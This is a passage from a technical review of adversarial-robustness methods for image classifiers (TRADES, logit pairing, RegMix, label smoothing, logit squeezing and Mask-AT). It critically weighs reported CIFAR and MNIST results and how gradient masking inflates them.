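Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, arrived at output matching in a different way. They began with the two-class case, where the label is $y=\pm1$ and the sign of a single score $f(x)$ is the prediction. The robust error is the share of images for which some perturbation within the budget produces a wrong prediction.

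Because a perturbation of zero is always within the budget, every image that the network misclassifies to begin with counts towards the robust error. The only other images that count are those that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. These two groups do not overlap, so

$$R_{\text{rob}}=\underbrace{\Pr\big[f(x)\,y\le0\big]}_{\text{natural error}}+\underbrace{\Pr\big[f(x)\,y>0,\;f(x)f(x')\le0\text{ for some }\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\big]}_{\text{boundary error}} .$$

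Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give the example of points spread evenly along a line, whose label switches after every interval of length ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a switch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

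Gradient descent cannot minimise either error directly, because both count images instead of measuring something continuous. For the natural error, an ordinary classification loss is the usual replacement. For the boundary error, Zhang and colleagues used

$$R_{\text{bdy}}\;\le\;\Pr\big[f(x)f(x')\le0\text{ for some }x'\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

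The first inequality drops the condition that the clean answer is correct. The second replaces the count with a decreasing loss φ that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative. The remaining term doesn't use the label $y$ and compares the network's output for the perturbed image with its output for the clean one. They also proved that no tighter bound of this kind exists in the worst case over all data distributions.

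The proofs cover two classes. For more classes, Zhang and colleagues replaced φ with the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, and they describe this extension as heuristic. Later papers, including *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024), write the method with the KL divergence:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(x_i,y_i)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_i)\,\|\,p(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k} .$$

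Here $p(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities and β stands for $1/\lambda$. The two versions differ by the entropy of $p(x)$, which measures how uncertain the clean prediction is. This entropy does not depend on the perturbation, so the attacker's search is the same in both versions. The cross-entropy penalty also rewards confident predictions on clean images.

### The inner maximisation and the weight β

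For each training image, TRADES searches for the perturbation that changes the network's probabilities most, regardless of the label. The search starts from the image plus a tiny amount of random noise, because at the clean image the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and PGD would never move. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues then took ten steps of 0.007 and limited the perturbation to 0.031 in either direction. The steps add up to 0.07, enough to cross the whole permitted range of 0.062.

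The weight β sets the trade-off between the two kinds of error. With a small β, training mostly minimises natural error. As β grows, training increasingly favours a network that gives the same answer everywhere, as in the example on the line. With an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured 87.01% clean accuracy and 44.68% accuracy under PGD for β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% for β = 5. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came by β = 3. Raising β from 3 to 5 added only 1.0 point of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points.

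Because the penalty does not use the label, it also stabilises the answers for images that the network gets wrong, which cannot improve robust accuracy. But it also works on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version that first trains an ordinary network, then uses its predictions on unlabelled images as targets for the robust network, on both clean and perturbed copies. As in FARE, these targets stay fixed, so they cannot drift towards the perturbed output.

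### TRADES under PGD and AutoAttack

Under 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031, TRADES had 56.61% accuracy with a 34-layer WideResNet and β = 6, compared with 47.04% for the adversarial training of Madry and others. The robust error of the TRADES network consisted of 15.1 points of natural error and 28.3 points of boundary error, compared with 12.7 and 40.3 for adversarial training. TRADES therefore had 12 points less boundary error, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

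With β = 1, TRADES was more accurate than adversarial training on both clean inputs (88.64% against 87.30%) and inputs perturbed by PGD (49.14% against 47.04%). Zhang and colleagues also won the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 other submissions. The average perturbation needed to fool their entry was 11.41% larger than for the runner-up, although attackers in that contest could see only the predicted labels.

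Increasing the attack to 1,000 PGD steps lowered accuracy for β = 6 by only 0.18 points, to 56.43%. Croce and Hein later measured 53.08% under AutoAttack, 3.35 points below the published result. Madry's network fell by a similar amount, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so the β = 6 network kept its lead of about nine points. The strongest single attack in AutoAttack used gradients, while random search alone left accuracy at 59.43%, so the network showed no sign of gradient masking.

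Some of that lead may come from the training recipe rather than the penalty. In the same evaluation, Rice and others trained a network with ordinary PGD adversarial training but stopped before it overfitted, and it reached 53.42%, slightly more than TRADES. Their network was also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either change.

### Gradient masking in some TRADES runs

The TRADES loss is not always safe, even though the published network succeeded. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with settings that differed only in the random seed. Some runs were normal, but others looked better under PGD and were much worse under AutoAttack.

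| TRADES on CIFAR-100, β = 3 | Clean (%) | Ten-step PGD (%) | Random search (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable run | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

In the unstable run, a black-box random search beat PGD by more than 16 points, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. PGD therefore ranked these two networks in the wrong order.

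The weight β strongly affected how often this happened. Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable when accuracy under PGD exceeded accuracy under random search by at least eight points. For each β, they trained ten networks at each of three batch sizes, with a learning rate of 0.1. All 30 runs were unstable with β = 1, 17 with β = 3 and one with β = 6. Small batches, high learning rates and datasets with many classes also increased the risk. These results do not apply directly to the CIFAR-10 networks of Zhang and colleagues, but they make the reported accuracy of those networks less certain for β = 1 than for β = 6, which has been tested with AutoAttack.

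To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues measured how much a PGD attack could still have gained, to first order, from the point $x^k$ where it stopped:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;(x+\delta-x^k)^\top\nabla_xL(x^k).$$

This quantity is near zero when the attack has converged. In unstable runs it jumped within a single epoch. At about the same time, training accuracy on the perturbed images rose close to accuracy on the clean images and in some epochs exceeded it, so the perturbations were helping the network. The gradient of the KL term also spiked, while that of the classification loss stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had adapted to the particular perturbations that the training attack finds. The failure resembles catastrophic overfitting, except that it happened with a multi-step attack. Some runs recovered by themselves. Li and colleagues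 propose adding random noise to the inputs whenever the quantity rises above a threshold.

### Why TRADES held up better

Engstrom and colleagues objected that logit pairing applies its classification loss to clean images, whereas adversarial training applies it to perturbed ones. This difference cannot be the main reason logit pairing failed, and could contribute only in combination with something else, because TRADES also uses labels only on clean images. The logit-pairing networks trained this way also kept 88.9% accuracy on MNIST against an attack with 10,000 restarts.

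Matching outputs evidently gives almost no protection unless training searches for damaging perturbations. Zhang and colleagues also tested stability training, an earlier method by Zheng and others that matches the outputs for an image and a copy with random noise. It had 94.64% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.15% under PGD. Clean logit pairing, which also trains without an attack, failed in the same way.

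Adversarial logit pairing does search for such points, but on ImageNet it used targeted attacks. These lower the loss for a chosen wrong class, which need not produce the perturbation that most increases the loss for the correct class. Mosbach and colleagues compared training on targeted and untargeted attacks on Tiny ImageNet, measuring accuracy under their strongest PGD attack with random targets. With pairing and half clean images, accuracy was 20.1% after training on untargeted attacks and 13.5% after training on targeted ones. When the classification loss used only clean images, the figures were 1.4% and 0.3%, so changing the training attack did not make that network robust.

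Another difference is that TRADES searches for the perturbation with the largest penalty, whereas logit pairing searches for the one with the largest classification loss and then penalises the distance between the clean and perturbed logits. Logit pairing would therefore not find a perturbation that moves the logits a long way but barely raises the loss. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a fundamental difference between the methods. It is a plausible explanation, but they did not test logit pairing or run an experiment that changed only this feature.

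The two penalties also respond differently to the same change in the logits. For small changes,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\approx\frac12\sum_{i<j}p_i\,p_j\,(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j)^2,\qquad \|\Delta z\|_2^2=\sum_i(\Delta z_i)^2 .$$

The KL divergence depends only on changes in the gaps between logits, and it gives most weight to the gaps between classes that the network considers likely. It therefore mainly penalises changes that threaten to change the network's decision. For two classes with a logit gap of 4, a perturbation that raises both logits by 1.5 leaves the decision as safe as before, so the KL divergence is zero, but the squared distance is 4.5. If the perturbation instead lowers the correct logit by 1.5 and raises the other by 1.5, the gap falls to 1 and the KL divergence is 0.24, while the squared distance is again 4.5. With an initial gap of 8, the same change leaves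 a gap of 5, and the KL divergence is only 0.005.

The experiments do not show that this advantage determines which penalty works better. Kannan and colleagues had tried a similar KL penalty from virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and others designed for learning from unlabelled images. On MNIST it improved on adversarial training, but the squared distance between logits did better across several settings. They suggested that the gradient of the KL divergence may become too small when the network is confident. Their test used PGD with default settings, so the ranking is weak evidence. Li and colleagues' unstable runs are stronger evidence that a KL penalty alone does not prevent gradient masking.

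Finally, attackers tested the two defences on very different tasks. Logit pairing failed worst on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, while the best-known TRADES result is for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, at 8/255. On MNIST, where both faced a budget of 0.3, logit pairing with half clean images kept 89.9% accuracy under 10,000 restarts, and TRADES kept about 93% under AutoAttack. This gap of about three points is much smaller than the two methods' reputations suggest, and the networks and attacks also differed. The experiments show most clearly that output matching needs a strong attack during training. How much the choice of penalty adds is still conjecture.

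### Output matching in fast adversarial training

Two methods from 2025 use output matching to improve forms of adversarial training that need less computation. One is You and Lee's quadratic bound on the adversarial loss. The last term of the bound is the logit-pairing penalty, with a weight that follows from the theory.

The other method builds on FGSM-PGK, a fast training method by Jia and others that starts each attack from a perturbation based on earlier epochs. FGSM-PGK penalises the squared distance between the outputs at the start and at the end of the attack, so it pairs two perturbed copies of the image. Liu and Ojha (2025), in *RegMix*, argue that a squared distance treats the two outputs too equally. Let $p_0$ be the probabilities at the start of the attack, $p_1$ those at the end and $p_c$ those for the clean image. RegMix replaces the squared distance with

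$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_0)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,p_1)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_c).$$

The KL divergence is not symmetrical. Between the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other, so weighting the two directions differently changes the training objective. On CIFAR-10, Liu and Ojha set α to 50 and both β and γ to 20, which puts the largest weight on the term that treats the output at the start of the attack as the target. The last term, which uses the clean image, is similar to the TRADES penalty.

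Liu and Ojha also cite Cui and others, who proposed revising the KL loss itself. Cui and others showed that the KL loss splits into a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy term, which can be adjusted separately. RegMix leaves each KL term whole and adjusts only the terms' relative weights.

The following results are for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the best checkpoint of each run.

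| Training | Clean (%) | 50-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 82.65 | 52.27 | 48.93 |
| FGSM-PGK, squared distance | 81.58 | 55.31 | 49.51 |
| RegMix without the clean target | 81.43 | 56.13 | 49.73 |
| RegMix | 80.08 | 56.83 | 49.86 |

RegMix gains 1.52 points over FGSM-PGK under PGD but only 0.35 under AutoAttack, which is 35 of the 10,000 test images. It also loses 1.5 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it gains 0.56 points under AutoAttack and loses 2.7 points of clean accuracy. These results hardly support Liu and Ojha's claim that RegMix improves robustness "significantly", and a different random seed could plausibly produce differences this large.

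RegMix looks more useful for keeping training stable. On a larger WideResNet, FGSM-PGK had 52.36% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint but 40.25% at the end of training. RegMix had 53.04% at both points. At a budget of 16/255, FGSM-PGK was slightly better at its best checkpoint (34.81% against 34.59%), but by the end of training it had fallen to 26.67%, while RegMix had 34.32%.

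## Softening the labels and shrinking the output scores

Logit pairing and TRADES limit how far the outputs move when an attacker perturbs the image. Another approach is to restrict the outputs themselves, by training on softened labels or penalising large logits. These methods need no attack during training and add little training time. But shrinking the logit gap makes a network more robust only if the gradient gap shrinks by a larger factor.

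### Defensive distillation

In 2016, Papernot and others proposed defensive distillation, an early defence of this kind. It trains one network on the original labels, then trains a second network using the first one's probabilities as labels. During training, both networks divide their logits by a temperature $T$ before computing probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities softer, so the label for a truck may give some weight to cars. At test time, $T$ is set back to 1.

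This last step left the early attacks without a useful gradient. If $T$ is 100 during training, the logits used to compute the probabilities at test time are 100 times as large as they were in training, so the probabilities saturate and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) write that distillation seemed an effective defence until Carlini and Wagner's attack broke it. That attack uses a margin-based loss, which saturated probabilities do not affect.

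Distillation also requires training two networks. Shafahi and colleagues credit Warde-Farley and Goodfellow with replacing it in 2016 with label smoothing, a common method for reducing overfitting that requires training only one network. Label smoothing does not inflate the logits at test time, so the failure of distillation does not by itself show that label smoothing fails.

### Two ways to shrink the logits

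Label smoothing takes a share α of the label away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all $C$ classes, including the correct one. The targets become

$$q_y = 1-\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{C},\qquad q_j=\frac{\alpha}{C}\quad (j\neq y).$$

With ordinary labels, a wider logit gap always lowers the cross-entropy loss. With smoothed labels, the loss is smallest when the probabilities equal the targets, which happens at a logit gap of

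$$\ln\frac{q_y}{q_j}=\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{C(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, and the ideal gap is 4.5. With α = 0.95, the targets are 0.145 and 0.095, and the ideal gap is 0.42. The correct class still has the largest target, so even this much smoothing need not reduce clean accuracy.

Goibert and Dohmatob prove that training on softened labels is the same as adding a penalty on the logits to the ordinary loss. For the formula above, the smoothed loss is

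$$L_{\text{smooth}}=L+\frac{\alpha}{C}\sum_{j\neq y}(z_y-z_j),$$

so label smoothing directly penalises the logit gaps.

Logit squeezing, which Kannan and colleagues introduced alongside logit pairing, penalises the size of the logits instead. In the version that Shafahi and colleagues used, the objective for a batch of images is

$$\sum_k L(\theta,x_k,y_k)+\beta\,\|Z\|_F ,$$

where $Z$ contains the logits of the whole batch and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

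A network can largely meet the objective of either method without becoming more robust. Dividing all the logits by 20 reduces a logit gap of 8.4 to 0.42, the target under heavy smoothing, but it shrinks the gradient gap by the same factor. Shafahi and colleagues saw much the same on MNIST, where smoothing alone shrank the gradient gap but the logit gap also collapsed, and the estimated robustness fell slightly.

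### Adding Gaussian noise

Their results changed when they also added random Gaussian noise to the training images. The table gives MNIST accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.3, under 40-step PGD with the cross-entropy loss. The noise level is the standard deviation, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| MNIST training | Noise | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.3 | 99.42 | 2.90 |
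| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | None | 99.36 | 0.00 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.39 | 15.59 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.3 | 99.40 | 70.97 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.7 | 99.04 | 66.34 |
| Squeezing, β = 2 | None | 64.14 | 0.00 |
| Squeezing, β = 2 | 0.5 | 99.21 | 79.13 |
| Adversarial training | None | 98.80 | 93.20 |

Smoothing and noise each achieved little alone, but together they left accuracy at 71%. With α = 0.95 and noise of 0.3, extending training from 100,000 to two million iterations raised accuracy from 60.70% to 83.60%, still well below adversarial training. Squeezing was harder to tune. With β = 10 and noise of 0.5, clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 75.76% after 100,000 iterations to 12.93% after 400,000.

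A short calculation suggests why noise and smoothing work together. Take two classes, let $g$ be the logit gap and $p$ the probability of the correct class, and suppose that noise with standard deviation σ changes the gap roughly linearly. The average of the ordinary loss over the noisy copies of an image is then approximately

$$L(g)+\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\sigma^2\,\|\nabla_x g\|_2^2 .$$

Noise therefore penalises the gradient gap, but the penalty fades as the network becomes confident. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, whereas smoothing with α = 0.95 keeps $p$ near 0.525, where the factor is 0.249. The same noise then penalises the gradient gap about 250 times as strongly. The penalty from smoothing is linear in the gap, so under this approximation noise does not change its average. Squeezing should have a similar effect, because it also stops $p$ from approaching 1.

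The measurements by Shafahi and colleagues fit this account. Smoothing with noise made the gradients of the logits smaller and more closely aligned, which sharply reduced the gradient gap. Squeezing with noise also made the gradients smaller and, unlike smoothing, widened the logit gap. Either method made about 400 of the 1,024 units in the last hidden layer of the MNIST networks inactive, about as many as adversarial training did.

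Shafahi and colleagues give a different but compatible reason. Adversarial examples lie slightly outside the set of natural images, and noise keeps the network's gradients small there too. In their experiments, weaker noise worked better against FGSM, while stronger noise worked better against iterative attacks, which travel further through this region. But a low average loss over random directions does not limit the loss in the worst direction, which is what an attacker looks for.

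### Comparison with adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues used much heavier smoothing and squeezing on CIFAR-10, with a 28-layer WideResNet. They compared their networks with the adversarially trained network of Madry and others at 8/255. The noise level is now given in 8-bit pixel values, and both PGD attacks took 20 steps.

| CIFAR-10 training | Noise | Clean (%) | PGD, cross-entropy (%) | PGD, margin-based (%) |
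|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 20 | 92.88 | 43.00 | 41.29 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 30 | 90.70 | 53.93 | 40.68 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 40 | 87.81 | 49.23 | 35.93 |
| Squeezing, β = 10 | 20 | 92.68 | 52.55 | 48.78 |
| Squeezing, β = 10 | 30 | 90.49 | 52.30 | 49.73 |
| Adversarial training | None | 87.25 | 45.84 | 46.90 |

The smoothed and squeezed networks in the table trained for 160,000 iterations, which took about a quarter of the computation of adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that these simple methods could match or exceed adversarial training, but their results support this only for squeezing. An attacker can use whichever loss works better, and against that loss no smoothed network kept more than 42.96% accuracy, compared with 45.84% for adversarial training.

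The cross-entropy attack evidently missed many adversarial examples when smoothing was used. The PGD results with the two losses are about one point apart for adversarial training, but 13 points apart for smoothing with noise of 30. Doubling the training time with noise of 40 widened this difference to more than 27 points, with 46.82% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 19.27% under the margin-based one.

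In Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-100 comparison, a squeezed network had 30.91% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 26.00% under 200-step PGD, while an adversarially trained one had 17.08% and 16.50%. The adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, because Li and colleagues' standard TRADES run on CIFAR-100 had 20.27% accuracy even under AutoAttack. Shafahi and colleagues report only cross-entropy attacks in their comparison.

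### What the checks for gradient masking missed

Shafahi and colleagues ran several checks for gradient masking on the CIFAR-10 network with β = 10 and noise of 30. They raised the perturbation budget step by step until PGD could replace the entire image, and accuracy fell to zero. They also restarted the 20-step cross-entropy attack, and accuracy fell from 52.3% with one start to 49.86% with nine, mostly over the first few restarts.

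Longer attacks with the margin-based loss reduced accuracy from 49.73% after 20 steps to 42.36% after 100 and 40.94% after 1,000. Shafahi and colleagues called the effect slight but acknowledged that it removed the network's advantage. The network of Madry and others had higher accuracy, 44.04%, even under AutoAttack.

Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around eight images along two random directions and found a smooth surface. They also plotted the loss along the sign of the gradient, where it rose clearly.

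These checks rule out the crudest kind of masking, in which the gradient is zero or meaningless. They do not show that PGD finds the adversarial examples within 8/255, because an attack with an unlimited budget can reach zero accuracy as long as the gradients eventually lead to misclassified inputs. At 50/255, more than six times the usual budget, a 30-step attack still left 14.48% accuracy, and it is hard to believe that this is real robustness. The plots cover two dimensions out of 3,072, and a random direction seldom resembles the path of an attack. Shafahi and colleagues reported the restarts and the extra steps separately, for different losses, so the effect of combining them is unknown.

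The black-box tests were too weak to be conclusive. Shafahi and colleagues generated adversarial examples on a public adversarially trained network and transferred them to their own. Smoothing kept up to 73% accuracy under seven-step PGD, compared with 64% for adversarial training, but they took the 64% from the paper by Madry and others instead of running the same test. Examples made on one differently trained network are also a weak attack. An attack that queries the defended network itself, such as Square Attack, would have been far more informative.

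One network in their full results looks especially suspicious. With α = 0.9 and noise of 30, its accuracy was 90.59% on clean images and 33.89% under 20-step PGD, but only 2.04% under FGSM and about 10% on transferred examples. Neither single-step FGSM nor transferred examples should reduce accuracy more than a 20-step white-box attack. Either this network's gradients were unreliable for PGD or something went wrong in the evaluation, and Shafahi and colleagues do not explain the result.

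Mosbach and others, using larger steps and many more restarts, broke squeezed networks of their own almost completely.

### Adversarial label smoothing

Goibert and Dohmatob claimed that smoothing improves robustness even without noise. In their main method, adversarial label smoothing, the correct class keeps $1-\alpha$ of the label and the class with the lowest logit receives all of α. The label can therefore change during training. Of all the labels that leave at least $1-\alpha$ on the correct class, this one gives the highest loss, and the resulting penalty is

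$$\alpha\,\big(z_y-\min_j z_j\big).$$

They describe the method as adversarial training applied to labels. The analogy is weak, because an attacker perturbs the image, not the label, and the worst label gives no information about the worst perturbation. The penalty also concerns the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, whereas an attacker usually needs to overcome only the smallest logit gap.

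Goibert and Dohmatob also tried standard label smoothing, a version that favours low-scoring classes less abruptly, and one that gives α to the wrong class with the highest score. They found no major differences overall and judged smoothing competitive with adversarial training under three-step PGD attacks. On MNIST, they attacked LeNet, a small convolutional network, with BIM, an iterative form of FGSM. The accuracies were as follows.

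| MNIST training | BIM, 0.2 (%) | BIM, 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Standard smoothing, α = 0.005 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Adversarial label smoothing, α = 0.005 | 81.3 | 81.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing, α = 0.4 | 60.6 | 48.4 |
| Adversarial training | 94.0 | 49.8 |

The smoothed networks' results at α = 0.005 are not credible measurements of robustness. Doubling the budget from 0.2 to 0.4, which let the attacker change every pixel value by up to 40% of its range, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the attack had almost certainly stopped making progress. Moving half a percent of the label to other classes is also a very small change to have raised accuracy from zero to 81%.

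Shafahi and colleagues tested smoothing without noise on MNIST at α = 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95. PGD from a random starting point reduced every network's accuracy to 0.00% at a budget of 0.3. The architecture and amounts of smoothing differed from those in the LeNet experiment, so this is not an exact replication, but the result contradicts the general claim.

Goibert and Dohmatob also note that they ran too few iterations of the Carlini–Wagner attack to break two of their other models, an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and LeNet on house numbers. They did not train a version of the residual network on adversarial examples for comparison because it would have taken too long.

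*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) later re-tested networks trained with label smoothing under a range of attack settings. It concluded that smoothing does not provide real or stable robustness, and that larger steps, restarts and different starting points matter most in defeating it.

### Smoothing within adversarial training

A more modest use of smoothing is to add it to adversarial training, where it only has to improve the network, not replace the attack. The network trains on perturbed images, and the softened labels mainly discourage it from fitting every training example with great confidence.

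*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compared many training settings on CIFAR-10 and recommends moderate label smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2. The benefit was not significant, especially in larger networks, and did not simply add to the benefits of other settings. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) cites *Bag of Tricks* for the finding that too much smoothing lowers robust accuracy.

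Their own results hardly support a strong version of that warning. They define the amount of smoothing, δ, as the total share of the label removed from the correct class, so δ = 0.5 leaves half. As an example of the harm, they report that TRADES had 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack without smoothing and 51.9% with δ = 0.5. In their other five comparisons, covering TRADES and ordinary adversarial training on three datasets, the smoothed network was 0.3 to 0.9 points more accurate. Differences this small could easily come from chance or from details of the training.

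Smoothing does not reliably help with uncertain labels either. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) added unlabelled images to adversarial training and labelled them with a classifier, so some labels were bound to be wrong. Smoothing these labels reduced robust accuracy, and the size of the drop had no clear relation to the amount of smoothing.

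### Mask-AT: smoothing that defeats PGD

Smoothing can do more harm to the evaluation than to the network when training uses a one-step attack. Naseer and colleagues built a deliberately misleading method, Mask-AT, to demonstrate this. For each training image, Mask-AT

1. adds uniform random noise of up to $\eta\varepsilon$ to every pixel value,
2. takes one FGSM step from there,
3. clips the perturbation back to ε, and
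4. trains on the result with a smoothed label.

Without label smoothing, an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and η = 6 had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Raising the smoothing parameter δ to 0.75, with nothing else changed, increased this to about 75%, and clean accuracy remained high. At δ = 0.75, the target is 0.25 for the correct class and 0.083 for each other class, and the ideal logit gap is 1.1.

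This result is especially relevant to Shafahi and colleagues' method because the noise is so large. With η = 6 the noise reaches 48/255, so clipping leaves the perturbation of most pixel values at +8/255 or −8/255, whatever the direction of the FGSM step. If that step has length 8/255, the final perturbation moves a pixel value only about 1.3/255 in the FGSM direction on average. Mask-AT is therefore much closer to training on smoothed labels with random noise than to adversarial training.

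Naseer and colleagues designed an attack to expose the masking, guided by a surrogate, another network whose gradients are not masked. At each step the attack pushes the defended network's logits away from those for the clean image and towards the surrogate's logits for the perturbed one. It also maximises a cross-entropy loss on the product of the two networks' logits. This product is divided by the length of the defended network's logit vector, so the scale of that network's logits does not affect the attack.

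The following results are for WideResNets at 8/255. Feature Scattering and adversarial mixup are published defences that combine smoothing with other ways of generating or mixing the perturbed training images. The guided attack took 50 steps.

| Training | δ | CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD (%) | CIFAR-10, guided (%) | CIFAR-100, 20-step PGD (%) | CIFAR-100, guided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-AT | 0.75 | 74.5 | 29.7 | 41.2 | 1.6 |
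| Feature Scattering | 0.5 | 70.5 | 40.9 | 42.9 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial mixup | 0.5–0.7 | 72.1 | 46.4 | 44.8 | 1.9 |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.5 | 47.5 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 23.4 |
| TRADES | 0.5 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 28.4 | 25.4 |

Mask-AT ranked first on CIFAR-10 under PGD but last under the guided attack. On CIFAR-100, the guided attack reduced the three defences that had looked strongest to less than 2% accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training and TRADES lost only a few points on either dataset, despite heavy smoothing. When Naseer and colleagues replaced the one-step attack in Mask-AT with a ten-step one, most of the masking disappeared.

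More PGD steps would not have revealed the problem on CIFAR-10, since Mask-AT still had 72.9% accuracy after 100 steps. The attacks in AutoAttack were more effective. Naseer and colleagues ran them separately on the CIFAR-100 network trained with Feature Scattering, and accuracy was 44.8% under PGD with cross-entropy, 24.7% under Square Attack, 8.34% under FAB and 3.0% under PGD with the difference of logits ratio. Square Attack is a black-box search, so the fact that it lowered accuracy by 20 points more than PGD with cross-entropy is a clear sign of masking. Changing PGD's loss was enough to expose nearly all of the masking.

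Naseer and colleagues attribute the masking to smoothed labels. They argue that these labels weaken the gradients that update the network, which makes the loss surface smooth only close to the training images. The experiment supports smoothing as a cause, because only δ changed. The theoretical argument is less convincing because it compares the gradients in training with and without smoothing, which does not show that the finished network's gradients will mislead an attacker. It also does not explain why ten-step training with the same labels is largely unaffected. A multi-step attack presumably keeps finding points where the loss rises, and training on them removes the regions where PGD would otherwise get stuck.

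### Features shared between classes

Researchers have also looked for why soft labels might help adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks suffer from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on perturbed test images peaks and then falls while accuracy on perturbed training images keeps rising. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) connects this decline to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

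Wheels help a network distinguish a truck from a frog, but they also raise the logit for cars. Under an ordinary truck label, any probability assigned to cars counts as an error. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on features that only trucks have. If an attacker disturbs those features, the network then has fewer others to identify a truck by.

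To measure the effect, Wei and colleagues multiplied each hidden feature by its final-layer weight for a class to get its contribution to that class's logit. They averaged these contributions over perturbed test images from the class, computed the cosine between the averages for every pair of classes, and added up the positive values. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network reached its best robust accuracy, 47.8%, at epoch 108, when the total was 25.6. By the end of training, at epoch 200, robust accuracy had fallen to 42.5% and the total to 9.0. After catastrophic overfitting in one-step training, the total was 2.1.

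Wei and colleagues formalise the argument in a model with three classes. Each class has its own feature with weight $w_1$, and each pair of classes shares a feature with weight $w_2$. They prove that a larger $w_2$, up to $w_1$, makes correct classification under attack more likely. Yet adversarial training sets $w_2$ to zero once the perturbation budget passes a threshold. Label smoothing raises this threshold and leads to a larger $w_2$ when the budget is below it.

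The explanation is plausible but applies less clearly to label smoothing than to distillation. Wei and colleagues took their soft labels from a teacher network, which can give a truck some probability of being a car and almost none of being a frog. With these labels, the similarity between classes changed little between the best epoch and the last. Uniform smoothing would give the car and frog classes the same probability. This makes no difference in the three-class model, where every pair of classes shares a feature in the same way, but real classes are not symmetrical. The measurements also show only that shared features and robust accuracy decline together, and overfitting could cause both declines.

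### Which images to smooth

Uniform smoothing also softens every training image's label by the same amount, however typical or unusual the image is. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that adversarial training should soften the labels of hard images more. They rank images' difficulty by how often the network misclassifies them during training.

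Perturbations make hard images disproportionately harder. In logistic regression, a hard image might have a score of 1 and an easy one a score of 5, both on the correct side of the boundary. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score is one minus the probability of the correct class, which is 0.27 for the hard image and 0.007 for the easy one. An attack that lowers both scores by 1 raises these values to 0.50 and 0.018. The hard image now affects the weight updates much more strongly, while the easy one still has little effect.

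Lee and colleagues tested the consequence by removing images from the CIFAR-10 training set, which contains 50,000.

| Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

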